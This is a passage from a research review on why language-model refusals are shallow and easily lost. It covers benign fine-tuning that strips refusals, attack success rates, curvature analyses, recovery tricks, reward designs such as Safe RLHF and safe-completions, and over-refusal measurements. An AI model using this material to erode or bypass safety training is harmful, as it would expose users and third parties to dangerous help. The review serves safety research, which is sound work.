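| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
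| Qwen, 10,000 refusals | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

When fine-tuning updated all the weights, 100 examples were enough to make every model answer most of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning on Dolly had a similar effect, and a Llama model trained to refuse with DPO went from answering 0% of harmful requests to answering 67%. With LoRA, the loss of refusals was much smaller at first but grew with the amount of data.

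Guo and colleagues also used two published methods to rank the Alpaca examples by how much their gradients conflicted with safety. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples with the least conflict still produced attack success rates of 53% to 71% in the three Llama versions, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. The researchers conclude that conflict affects how much safety is lost but isn't necessary for the loss. However, the low-ranked examples may still have some conflict, and those chosen by one of the methods did less damage than random examples in all three versions.

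Refusal declined more than another learned skill, answering science questions. The researchers trained copies of the models on science questions and then on the same kind of harmless data. After 100 harmless examples, accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen.

The released Llama model also fell from 68.6% to 55.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing. In Llama, at least, the fine-tuning did broad damage beyond removing refusals.

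A refusal rate can also exaggerate a small internal change. Suppose a model always begins its response with the highest-scoring opening, and on most harmful requests a refusal scores 2 points higher than a compliant opening. If fine-tuning lowered the refusal's score by 1.5 points, the model would still refuse those requests, but lowering it by 2.5 points would make the model comply with them. Accuracy on a varied set of questions would fall more gradually, because the score gaps between right and wrong answers vary across questions.

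### Curvature in the last layers

Guo and colleagues explain the loss as a failure of routing. On their account, the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. Part of their evidence is Fisher curvature, which measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to small changes in its weights. If the weights move a small distance α in some direction, the outputs change by roughly

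$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,\alpha^2$$

where λ is the curvature in that direction. With a step of 0.1, a curvature of 1 gives a divergence of 0.005, and a curvature of 100 gives 0.5. High curvature means that a small update can change behaviour a great deal.

Curvature for refusals was concentrated in a few directions, with the sharpest accounting for 49% of the measured total, compared with 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sharpest curvature in the last layer's feed-forward block rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and about 1.2 for science questions. In the middle layers, refusal curvature fell.

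The rise in curvature could be a result of lost refusals as well as a cause. The researchers estimate curvature by squaring the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, and that gradient grows whenever refusal becomes less likely. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of a refusal's first token from 0.9 to 0.5, the gradient on that token's score rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and its square from 0.01 to 0.25. This 25-fold increase would occur even if refusal had not depended on an unusually sensitive part of the model. Science accuracy fell less, so we would expect curvature to rise less there.

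In another test, the researchers copied the last layer's activations at the first position of the answer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal. But the model chooses its next token from the last layer's activations, so copying them should restore nearly all of that preference wherever the fault began.

The researchers converted the activations at each layer into token scores and compared words that open a refusal with words that open a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned model, scores for the refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but scores for the compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This suggests that some of the refusal signal survived fine-tuning but was outweighed by a stronger tendency to answer.

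### How harm could build up during training

Gradients change as a model's weights move, so two gradients that start perpendicular can later conflict. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* how fine-tuning on a harmless task could eventually change the weights that refusal depends on.

Take a model with two weights, both starting at zero. The harmless task mainly uses *u*, while refusal is sensitive to *s*. Suppose the task loss is

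$$L(u,s) = -u - us$$

At the start, changing *s* alone has no effect on this loss, so the task's gradient points entirely along *u* and refusal looks safe. Training then raises *u* at a rate of about 1, so after time *t* it is about *t*. Once *u* is above zero, raising *s* also lowers the loss. Training therefore raises *s* at a rate equal to *u*, which makes *s* about *t*²/2. If the damage to refusal is ½λ*s*², it comes to

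$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\tfrac{t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{\lambda t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. An observer would see almost nothing at first and then an apparently sudden collapse.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the early part of training. Their proof assumes that refusal is sensitive to only a few directions in the weights, and that the curvature of the task loss bends the path of training towards those directions. They call the resulting loss of safety inevitable, but it is inevitable only when both conditions hold. They did not measure the bending directly, because doing so takes too much computation for a large model.

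Two small chat models were fine-tuned, and the harmfulness of their answers was scored from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. Each table cell gives the score after training with LoRA, then the score after training all the weights.

| Harmless data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.07 / 2.15 | 1.10 / 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 / 2.92 | 1.31 / 1.76 |
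| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 / 3.42 | 1.10 / 1.38 |

With LoRA, training on the summaries and mathematics problems left Llama as safe as before, but the same 100 mathematics problems made Qwen much less safe. The theory could explain this if the path bends less in some models than in others, but we can't tell whether that is the reason without measuring the bending.

The researchers also calculated how far each finished update had moved the weights in directions that matter for safe answers. When all the weights could change, this score was mostly higher for the more damaging datasets, but the pattern was less clear with LoRA. Because the score is based on the finished update, it doesn't establish that curvature caused the weights to move in those directions.

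### Training settings

The size of the loss also depends on ordinary training choices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run each experiment once with fixed settings and have rarely tested different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the damage to safety. They fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly with ordinary settings and then with the best combination of learning rate, batch size and related settings they found. They also tried keeping a running average of the weights during training, which limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Each cell gives three percentages: the attack success rate on AdvBench, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak,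 and the score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Phi-3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 16.0 / 57.5 / 80.5 | 63.5 / 83.1 / 88.6 | 49.0 / 80.0 / 82.9 |
| Best settings | 4.6 / 48.9 / 74.8 | 13.3 / 66.7 / 80.0 | 18.3 / 65.7 / 77.6 |
| Averaged weights | 2.5 / 37.3 / 80.0 | 3.1 / 70.6 / 87.6 | 1.5 / 49.4 / 78.6 |

Better settings prevented most of the loss on AdvBench. They helped less against the harder WildJailbreak attacks, some of which may have worked before the fine-tuning. Scores on harmless prompts also fell by 5 to 9 points, so part of the improvement could come from refusing more often in general. Averaging the weights avoided most of that drop in Llama and Qwen.

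The model still learned with the slower settings. Llama scored 4.89 out of 10 for following instructions with the best combination of settings, compared with 4.46 with the ordinary one.

These results may partly explain why Guo and colleagues found such a severe loss. When training all the weights, they used a learning rate of 0.00005, the same rate at which Kim and colleagues saw Llama 2 lose much of its safety early in training. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but Llama's broad loss of general knowledge also suggests that the training was aggressive.

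The choice of fine-tuning data also affects whether a model keeps its refusals. Kim and colleagues found an attack success rate of 16.0% after fine-tuning on Dolly, but with ORCA, another collection of ordinary instructions, the rate was 0.0% after 15,000 examples and 0.2% after 50,000. A model can therefore learn from tens of thousands of helpful answers and keep its refusals. The researchers checked whether ORCA was more similar to safety data, but the similarity was so low for every dataset that it probably can't explain the difference.

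They also added random noise to the weights of a chat model. Refusals disappeared at a noise level that lowered general performance only slowly, so refusal can be fragile even when nothing is training the model to be helpful. However, their keyword test counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer is incoherent.

### Quick recovery

A few safety examples can quickly restore refusals that fine-tuning has removed. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with only 10 safety examples after the 100-example fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. They take this as a sign that the models had kept their internal representations of harm. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly concludes that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the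 weights without erasing it.

The recovery experiment did not try the same 10 examples on a helpful model that had never learned to refuse. Without that control, the result is hard to interpret. If such a model learned just as quickly, the result would show that refusal is easy to teach, but little about what the other models had kept. The study also did not check whether the recovered models refused too much. Most general scores held up, but after recovery the Qwen version with 10,000 extra refusals fell from 78.6% to 65.5% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

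The researchers could also recover refusals without any training by starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals, this lowered the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. In the version with 256 safety examples, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. But Qi, Panda and colleagues saw large reductions in base models too, so a refusal opening can work even when there is no earlier safety training to recover.

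In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) studied three models that take spoken requests, each with an encoder that converts sound into input for a language model. They fine-tuned the language model on harmless recordings and left the encoder unchanged. In the worst case, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 4.6% to 87.1%. A random sample of recordings of the same size raised it only to 5.4%, so the choice of recordings mattered far more than the choice of examples had in Guo and colleagues' text experiments.

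In the two models whose activations the researchers examined, the signal along the refusal direction collapsed in the late layers. They infer that the models still detected harm but had stopped refusing. Fine-tuning left the encoder unchanged, but this is weak support for their inference because the encoder only represents the sound. The language model, whose weights did change, still has to identify the request as harmful. The measurement is also unreliable in one of the models, because its refusal direction comes from comparing 519 refusals with a single compliant answer.

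A further test gives better evidence that the fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful requests. When the researchers added a system prompt telling the models to refuse such requests, attack success on AdvBench fell to nearly zero. The models must have been distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, unless they had started refusing everything.

Roh and colleagues think text models are different and lose both harm detection and refusal. Guo and colleagues' layer readings suggest otherwise, as does Zhao and colleagues' finding that models trained to accept harmful instructions still represented the harm internally.

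### Fragility and joint training

We would expect refusals to be lost and recovered quickly if only a thin link connects the recognition of harm to the opening words of a refusal. The constrained training loss that Qi, Panda and colleagues designed fits this explanation, because it preserved most refusals by limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first few tokens. But stock wording, late safety training and the training objective could each produce a thin link, as could joint training.

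Guo and colleagues took released models that were already helpful and added a training stage containing only 10,000 refusals. This comes close to a direct test of joint training within one stage. After 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate was lower than in the released model for Llama (59.6% compared with 75.4%) but slightly higher for Qwen (67.5% compared with 63.6%). On StrongREJECT, the added refusals raised the share of attacks a model resisted from 44.8% to 90.5%, but 100 harmless examples brought it back to 47.0%. Refusals learned in a separate stage can therefore be just as easy to lose. The test doesn't rule out an effect of earlier joint training, because the released models had probably learned both goals together.

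How well refusals survive later fine-tuning can also vary greatly even when developers combine helpfulness and refusal in the same way. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on different amounts of HH-RLHF data, then fine-tuned each model on mathematics problems. Afterwards, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against the model trained on 22,500 preference examples and 15% of the time against the one trained on 65,600. More data also meant more training, so the number of examples may not explain the difference.

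The weights of the model with the most preference data were moved further along the main directions of its alignment update, without any new training. This strengthened the existing safety training and made it much harder to undo. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the modified model's attack success rate was 7%, compared with 52% for the unmodified model.

Joint training could still contribute to fragility by making refusal depend on weights that helpful tasks also change. In Springer and colleagues' theory, this might make training on those tasks more likely to bend towards the directions that refusal is sensitive to. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that training a model to stop refusing harmless requests can also weaken its refusals of harmful ones, which suggests that the two kinds of refusal share part of a mechanism. A proper test would compare models that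 learned the two goals jointly with models that learned them separately, after the same harmless fine-tuning. Both groups would need to refuse equally firmly before that fine-tuning.

Training for helpfulness and refusal together during later fine-tuning protects refusals better than training on helpful answers alone. Perin and colleagues tested Bianchi and colleagues' approach of mixing safety examples into the new data. Making safety examples 2.5% of the mixture lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 52% to 0% with Dolly, from 32% to 4% with Alpaca and from 11% to 0% with mathematics data. Mathematics accuracy fell by less than one point. Kim and colleagues found that rehearsing safety examples during fine-tuning on Dolly lowered Llama 2's attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.8%, with only a small loss in instruction following.

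## Separate and combined reward signals compared

If refusal is shallow because training uses one reward signal to teach two conflicting goals, separating the signals should make it deeper. Developers have tried this at several points in training. They can ask people separate questions about helpfulness and harm, train a separate reward model for each, treat safety as a constraint the model must meet, or use different rewards for different prompts.

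All of these methods are still forms of joint training because they train one model for both goals in the same stage. They can avoid the kind of conflict that *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* describes within a single reward model, but both goals still share the chat model's weights.

### A reward, a cost and a multiplier

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness in the labels, the models and the objective. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it as safe or unsafe. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In HH-RLHF, workers had judged each pair of answers on only one of the two goals.

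Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the gain is larger than it looks. If all pairs were equally hard, 61.7% agreement would mean that about 74% of annotators favoured the more popular answer, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap between the two answers' scores would be about 1.05. On the same assumption, the separate labels would give gaps of about 1.44 for helpfulness and 1.31 for safety.

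The helpfulness labels train an ordinary reward model, *R*. The harmlessness labels train a cost model, *C*, which gives more harmful answers higher scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_a)-C(y_b)) + \log\sigma(s_a C(y_a)) + \log\sigma(s_b C(y_b))\big]$$

Here *y*<sub>a</sub> is the more harmful answer of the pair and *y*<sub>b</sub> is the less harmful one. The sign *s* is +1 for an answer that annotators marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The first term ranks the two answers, and the other two terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

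Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero, but this is hard to enforce in RL. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

The number *d* sets how far below zero the average must be. In practice, training maximises *R* − λ*C*, raising the multiplier λ while the model breaks the limit and lowering it once the model meets the limit.

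Suppose answering a harmful request has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of +1, while refusing has a reward of 0.1 and a cost of −1. Answering then scores 0.9 − λ and refusing scores 0.1 + λ, so refusing scores higher once λ exceeds 0.4. If λ starts at 0.2, training at first favours answering. The average cost then exceeds the limit, λ rises above 0.4, and training begins to favour refusal. For the question about killing weeds, both responses are safe and cost −1, so answering scores 0.8 higher whatever λ is.

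That last result depends on an accurate cost model. If the word "kill" led the cost model to give the gardening advice a cost of +0.2, refusing would score higher than giving the advice once λ passed about 0.67. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF's cost model makes this kind of error because it is too sensitive to trigger words. Keeping the cost separate from the reward does not correct the error.

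A limit on average cost also lets safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose half the prompts are harmful, and each response has a cost of +1 if it is harmful and −1 if it is safe. With *d* = 0, a model could answer every harmful request and still meet the limit, because its average cost would be zero. With *d* = 0.9, it could answer at most one harmful request in ten.

### What Safe RLHF improved

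Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model that gave harmful responses to 53.1% of their test prompts. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.5%. The model's helpfulness rating from human judges rose by 364 Elo points, which on the usual scale means it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original model.

The researchers ran two further comparisons to test the separation itself. In the first, annotators gave the first-round answers a single overall preference, and the researchers used those labels to train a model with ordinary RLHF. It became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. In the second, the researchers kept the separate reward and cost models but fixed the weight on cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and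 moderate weights did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

The second comparison supports adjusting the weight during training. It doesn't test whether separate reward models help, because both methods used them. At any one step, Safe RLHF also maximises a weighted sum, so the covariance law applies to it as it does to training with a fixed weight. The tests covered helpfulness and harm but included no standard measure of over-refusal.

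In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) tightened the limit on average cost. They train against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of that cost, then test the finished model on held-out prompts and reject it if they can't be confident that it meets the limit. In 30 runs at a 90% confidence level, none returned a model that broke the limit.

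I'm less sure what that limit means, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone, without the safe and unsafe labels. Rankings determine only the differences between costs, so adding the same number to every cost would leave the loss unchanged. A cost of zero therefore doesn't necessarily correspond to what an annotator would call safe.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer. This could make answers safer, but it can't deepen the refusal behaviour the model has learned.

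### Two reward models, or a list of rules

Meta's Llama 2 chat models also learned from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Chittepu and colleagues list Llama 2 among systems that combine such scores heuristically. Dai and colleagues object that developers have to adjust the balance between the two by hand.

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, kept a reward model for helpfulness but replaced the safety model with rules. A language model checks each answer against short statements, such as whether it contains an apology, judges the user or complies with the request. The total reward is

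$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where φ<sub>*i*</sub> is typically the probability that statement *i* is true of the answer. The researchers fit the weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub> to synthetic answers that they rank according to the safety policy.

The model trained with rules scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback. A baseline trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so the human feedback made the overall balance worse. Mu and colleagues warn that annotators without precise instructions can make a model overcautious. Their comparison changes both who judges safety and how the scores are combined, so separating the reward signals may not be what helped.

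For requests that the model should refuse outright, the rules favour a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. Labunets's experiments suggest that uniform openings concentrate refusal in fewer directions. A separate safety reward could therefore make refusal shallower if it rewards the same few words every time.

### Different rewards for different prompts

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. Its method, TARS, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason before it answers. On harmful prompts, the reward comes from a moderation system that scores how harmful the answer is. On harmless prompts, including some that only sound dangerous, the reward comes from a general reward model.

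The harmless prompts were essential. When the researchers trained the model on harmful prompts with the safety reward alone, its responses became much shorter and it defaulted to refusing even harmless requests. Training for safety alone produced the cruder behaviour, much as the harmlessness-only reward models favoured refusal almost everywhere.

To test the split, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues used the general reward model for every prompt. With half the prompts harmful and half harmless, this single reward gave a trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests equivalent to that of the split rewards. Splitting the rewards let them cover a wider range of that trade-off without clearly improving it. Raising the share of harmful prompts made the model safer than the single reward allowed, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

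*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* provides stronger evidence on over-refusal. Its reward includes usefulness only on harmless prompts. The table shows over-refusal on XSTest for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with different parts of the method removed.

| Version | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1.2 |
| Without prompt-specific rewards | 7.8 |
| Without the KL penalty on harmless prompts | 6.6 |
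| Without either | 14.4 |

Prompt-specific rewards clearly helped, but the benefit may have come more from rewarding usefulness than from separating the reward signals. Rewarding only safety gives a model little incentive to answer harmless questions. The KL penalty made a similar difference, even though it doesn't reward helpfulness.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses two judges. One scores the safety of the reasoning and the answer separately on harmful prompts, and the model gets a higher reward if it recognises the harm early in its reasoning. The other scores over-refusal on harmless prompts.

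### Different rewards within one response

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) wanted a model to consider harmful interpretations of a request before answering. On harmful prompts, they rewarded harmful content in the reasoning, up to a cap, and safety in the final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness.

For harmful prompts, one reward encouraged safe answers and the other encouraged harmful reasoning. Adding the two and applying the sum to the whole response worked badly. The answers soon stopped getting safer, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. This spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. The researchers then skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe, but this made the reasoning less harmful, contrary to the second reward's purpose. Training became stable when each reward applied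 only to its own part of the response.

The evaluation combined resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts into one score between 0 and 1. The model trained with separate rewards scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 when the rewards were added together and 0.892 when only the answer was rewarded for safety. The score is a quadratic mean, which is lenient towards models that do well on only one measure, so a model that refused everything would still get 0.71. Each result comes from averaging the weights of four training runs, so we can't see how much the runs varied.

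This is the closest comparison of separate and combined signals, because the models scoring 0.930 and 0.910 had the same rewards, data and starting point. But the competing goals were harmful reasoning and safe answers, rather than helpfulness and refusal. The result shows that a summed reward can fail to teach opposite behaviours in different parts of a response.

### Separate data in Command A

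Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, trained a safety specialist from a general instruction-following model (*Command A*, 2025). Cohere split the data into examples where the model should refuse and examples where it should answer. During preference training, the company used pairs of answers to train helpfulness and supervised fine-tuning to train safety, and gave the two losses equal weight.

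The developers found that SFT was more efficient for making the model safer and that preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal. They also call the split crucial because it let them balance the two kinds of data differently, but they give no scores for an unsplit version alongside this claim.

Cohere then averaged the safety specialist's weights with those of specialists in other skills. The merged model went through a final "polishing" stage of SFT, preference training and RL, which used a general reward model trained on human preferences. Cohere reports that polishing, which came after the goals had been recombined, did more than anything else to help the model respond safely and helpfully.

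Cohere's refusals were also worded differently from those OpenAI's rules rewarded. Cohere trained the model not to apologise when refusing, because apologies are a common artefact of safety datasets.

### One reward for safe and useful answers

OpenAI adopted a more tightly combined reward for GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes two models that score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is their product:

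$$r = h \times s$$

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The following invented scores show how multiplying scores differs from adding them, using a weighted sum that puts 60% of the weight on helpfulness.

| Response to a harmful request | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
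| Partly unsafe answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safe guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The full harmful answer scores higher than the bare refusal under the weighted sum, but it scores zero under the product, however useful it is. The partly unsafe answer scores higher than the bare refusal even under the product, so a lenient safety score could still reward unsafe answers over refusals. The refusal with guidance scores highest under both rewards.

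OpenAI's researchers compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, pretraining and other post-training. On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, the safe-completion version was safer than the refusal-trained version on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on benign and openly malicious requests. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

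Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this increase is built into the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. Human ratings are a better check. On 2,000 prompts, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's in 30%.

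The safe-completion version differed in its SFT examples as well as its reward. Those examples included partial answers as a third option besides complying and refusing, so we can't attribute the gain to multiplying the scores. Still, the model became more helpful without becoming less safe overall, even though it was trained with a single reward for both goals.

### Tests of depth, directions and durability

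Nearly all of these studies measured how often models gave harmful answers and how useful or overcautious the models were. The table separates those tests from any evidence about the three kinds of shallowness.

| Study | Main tests | Evidence on depth, directions or durability |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Harm and helpfulness | None |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Harm and helpfulness | None |
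| Mu and colleagues | Safety and usefulness | None |
| Kim, Tajwar and colleagues | Attacks and over-refusal | Activations, but not for split against single rewards |
| *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* | Harm, attacks and over-refusal | None |
| Kim and Kumar | Attacks and over-refusal | Recovery from harmful reasoning |
| *Command A* | Over-refusal and internal safety tests | None |
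| *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* | Safety, helpfulness and severity of harm | None |

Kim and Kumar came closest to measuring token depth. For two sets of harmful requests, they placed several harmful sentences at the start of the model's reasoning, let the model continue, and scored the safety of its final answer from 0 to 1.

| Training | ClearHarm | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reward for the answer only | 0.869 | 0.769 |
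| Both rewards, added together | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Both rewards, kept separate | 0.901 | 0.815 |

Most of the improvement came from introducing the reward for harmful reasoning. Keeping the rewards separate added only 0.007 and 0.017. That reward probably helped more because it makes the model write the kind of text it then has to recover from, which gives it practice similar to training on recovery examples.

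The test also lets the model choose how to start its answer. A model that reasons its way through harmful text and then opens its answer with "I'm sorry" would do well, even if it couldn't stop halfway through a harmful answer.

TARS offers a smaller hint of depth. Under one attack, the TARS-trained model sometimes began with a phrase such as "Sure, here's a guide to" and then switched to a refusal. In a two-dimensional map of its activations, attack prompts also lay further from harmless lookalikes than in models trained with SFT, DPO or RL without reasoning. Distances in such maps are hard to interpret, and the researchers didn't compare separate and combined rewards on either measure.

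Safe-completions could deepen safety training for another reason. The first words of a bare refusal usually determine whether the answer will be harmful. A safe completion may start like any helpful answer and become unsafe only if it later adds dangerous detail. In Young's terms, the later tokens would then carry more harm information, so training would tend to change them. OpenAI's experiments didn't test this.

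Llama 2 provides the most useful evidence on separate reward models, because other researchers have studied its chat models closely. Its developers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, but its refusals were still shallow in all three senses. In experiments by Qi, Arditi and their colleagues, refusals depended mainly on the first few tokens of the response, mostly disappeared when one direction was removed from the model's activations and there was no system prompt, and weakened after fine-tuning on everyday instructions.

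Separate reward models could still have made refusal less shallow. When Bach and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, Llama 2 resisted far more often than Llama 3.1 or Qwen3. But these models differ in so many other ways that we can't tell whether the reward models caused the gap.

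## Safety taught with reasons or during pretraining

Two rival explanations of shallow refusal don't depend on how developers reward helpfulness and safety. The training examples may teach the model little more than a refusal phrase, or developers may introduce safety too late in training. Researchers have tested the first explanation by changing what refusals contain, and the second by adding safety text to pretraining data.

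### What a reason adds

According to *DeShortcut-Align*, training on stock refusals does little to make a model learn what a request means. A rationale explains what is wrong with the particular request, so its wording depends on what the user asked.

Suppose the rationales in a dataset name five kinds of harm equally often. A model that detects only that a request is harmful gives the correct kind a probability of 1/5, so its loss at that word is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. To lower the loss further, the model has to use more of the request. It might do this without understanding the harm, just by copying the word from the prompt.

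Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part of a refusal causes over-refusal. They took 256 harmful requests with safe answers from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and split each answer into a refusal statement and a rationale. They then fine-tuned separate copies of four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions plus the harmful requests, paired with the statements, the rationales, or both. Each cell in the table gives three percentages: harmless XSTest prompts answered, direct harmful requests answered, and harmful requests answered on four harder benchmarks.

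| Safety answers contain | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48 / 2 / 25 | 56 / 1 / 27 |
| Rationale only | 71 / 6 / 20 | 75 / 6 / 15 |
| Statement, then rationale | 39 / 2 / 21 | 49 / 0 / 16 |

Both models were more resistant on the harder benchmarks when trained on a statement and a rationale than when trained on a statement alone. Compared with training on the rationale alone, including the statement hardly changed that resistance, but it made both models refuse far more harmless prompts. Training on rationales alone slightly reduced safety on direct requests. All three versions were trained on the same ordinary examples, so mixing in helpfulness data can't explain the differences between them.

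Any fixed opening seems to cause some of the problem. When Kim and Kim began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, down from 71%. Moving the refusal statement to the end of the answer raised the rate from 39% to 60%, and using 15 different statements raised it from 39% to 55%. A fixed opening may turn the first token into a quick decision about whether the prompt resembles the safety examples.

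In another test, the researchers attached the statement only to requests containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. The effect wasn't always limited to the chosen word. Llama answered 42% of harmless questions containing "money", down from 60%, even when the statement was attached to requests containing a different word.

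The same pattern appeared without any training. Kim and Kim put a few example conversations in the prompt of the base Llama model. The model answered 81% of the harmless prompts when the example refusals contained only rationales, and 52% when they also contained statements. No weights changed, so conflicting gradients can't have produced this gap.

These tests measure which prompts a model refuses, but not whether it would stop after starting a harmful answer. Training on rationales gives the model no practice at stopping, because the rationales never appear partway through a harmful answer.

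### Reasoning before refusing

In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the stock refusal but added a reflection on the request before the refusal. They fine-tuned 15 base models of 2 billion to 70 billion parameters on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests. Llama 2 70B answered 96% of harmless XSTest prompts when trained with reflections written by GPT-4, compared with 64% when trained without reflections. Its rate of harmful answers stayed at or near zero. Reflections the models wrote themselves were less effective.

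This improvement probably came from the model considering the request before answering. The wording of the refusals can't explain it, because they still used a standard sentence. Released chat models improved similarly without further training. When told to think first, Gemma 7B answered 68% of the harmless prompts, up from 52%. It could already recognise some of those requests as harmless, but didn't use that ability when it answered immediately.

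A written policy goes further than a rationale for a single decision by giving general rules for when to refuse and when to answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model these rules, then training it to recall the relevant ones as it reasons, before it answers. OpenAI used the method for its o-series reasoning models. *STAR-1* (2025), an open version, has a policy for each of eight categories of harm, with an objective and rules for responding. In principle, a model could apply such rules to requests unlike any in its training data.

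According to Si and colleagues, OpenAI's method reduces over-refusal and helps prevent jailbreaks. STAR-1, the open version, did much worse on over-refusal in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). The paper tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts before safety training, 36.4% after STAR-1, and 41.2% after SafePath, another safety method. Both trained versions refused every harmful request that was stated outright, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered pieces of text. Learning to reason from a policy therefore doesn't ensure that a model will judge requests by their meaning.

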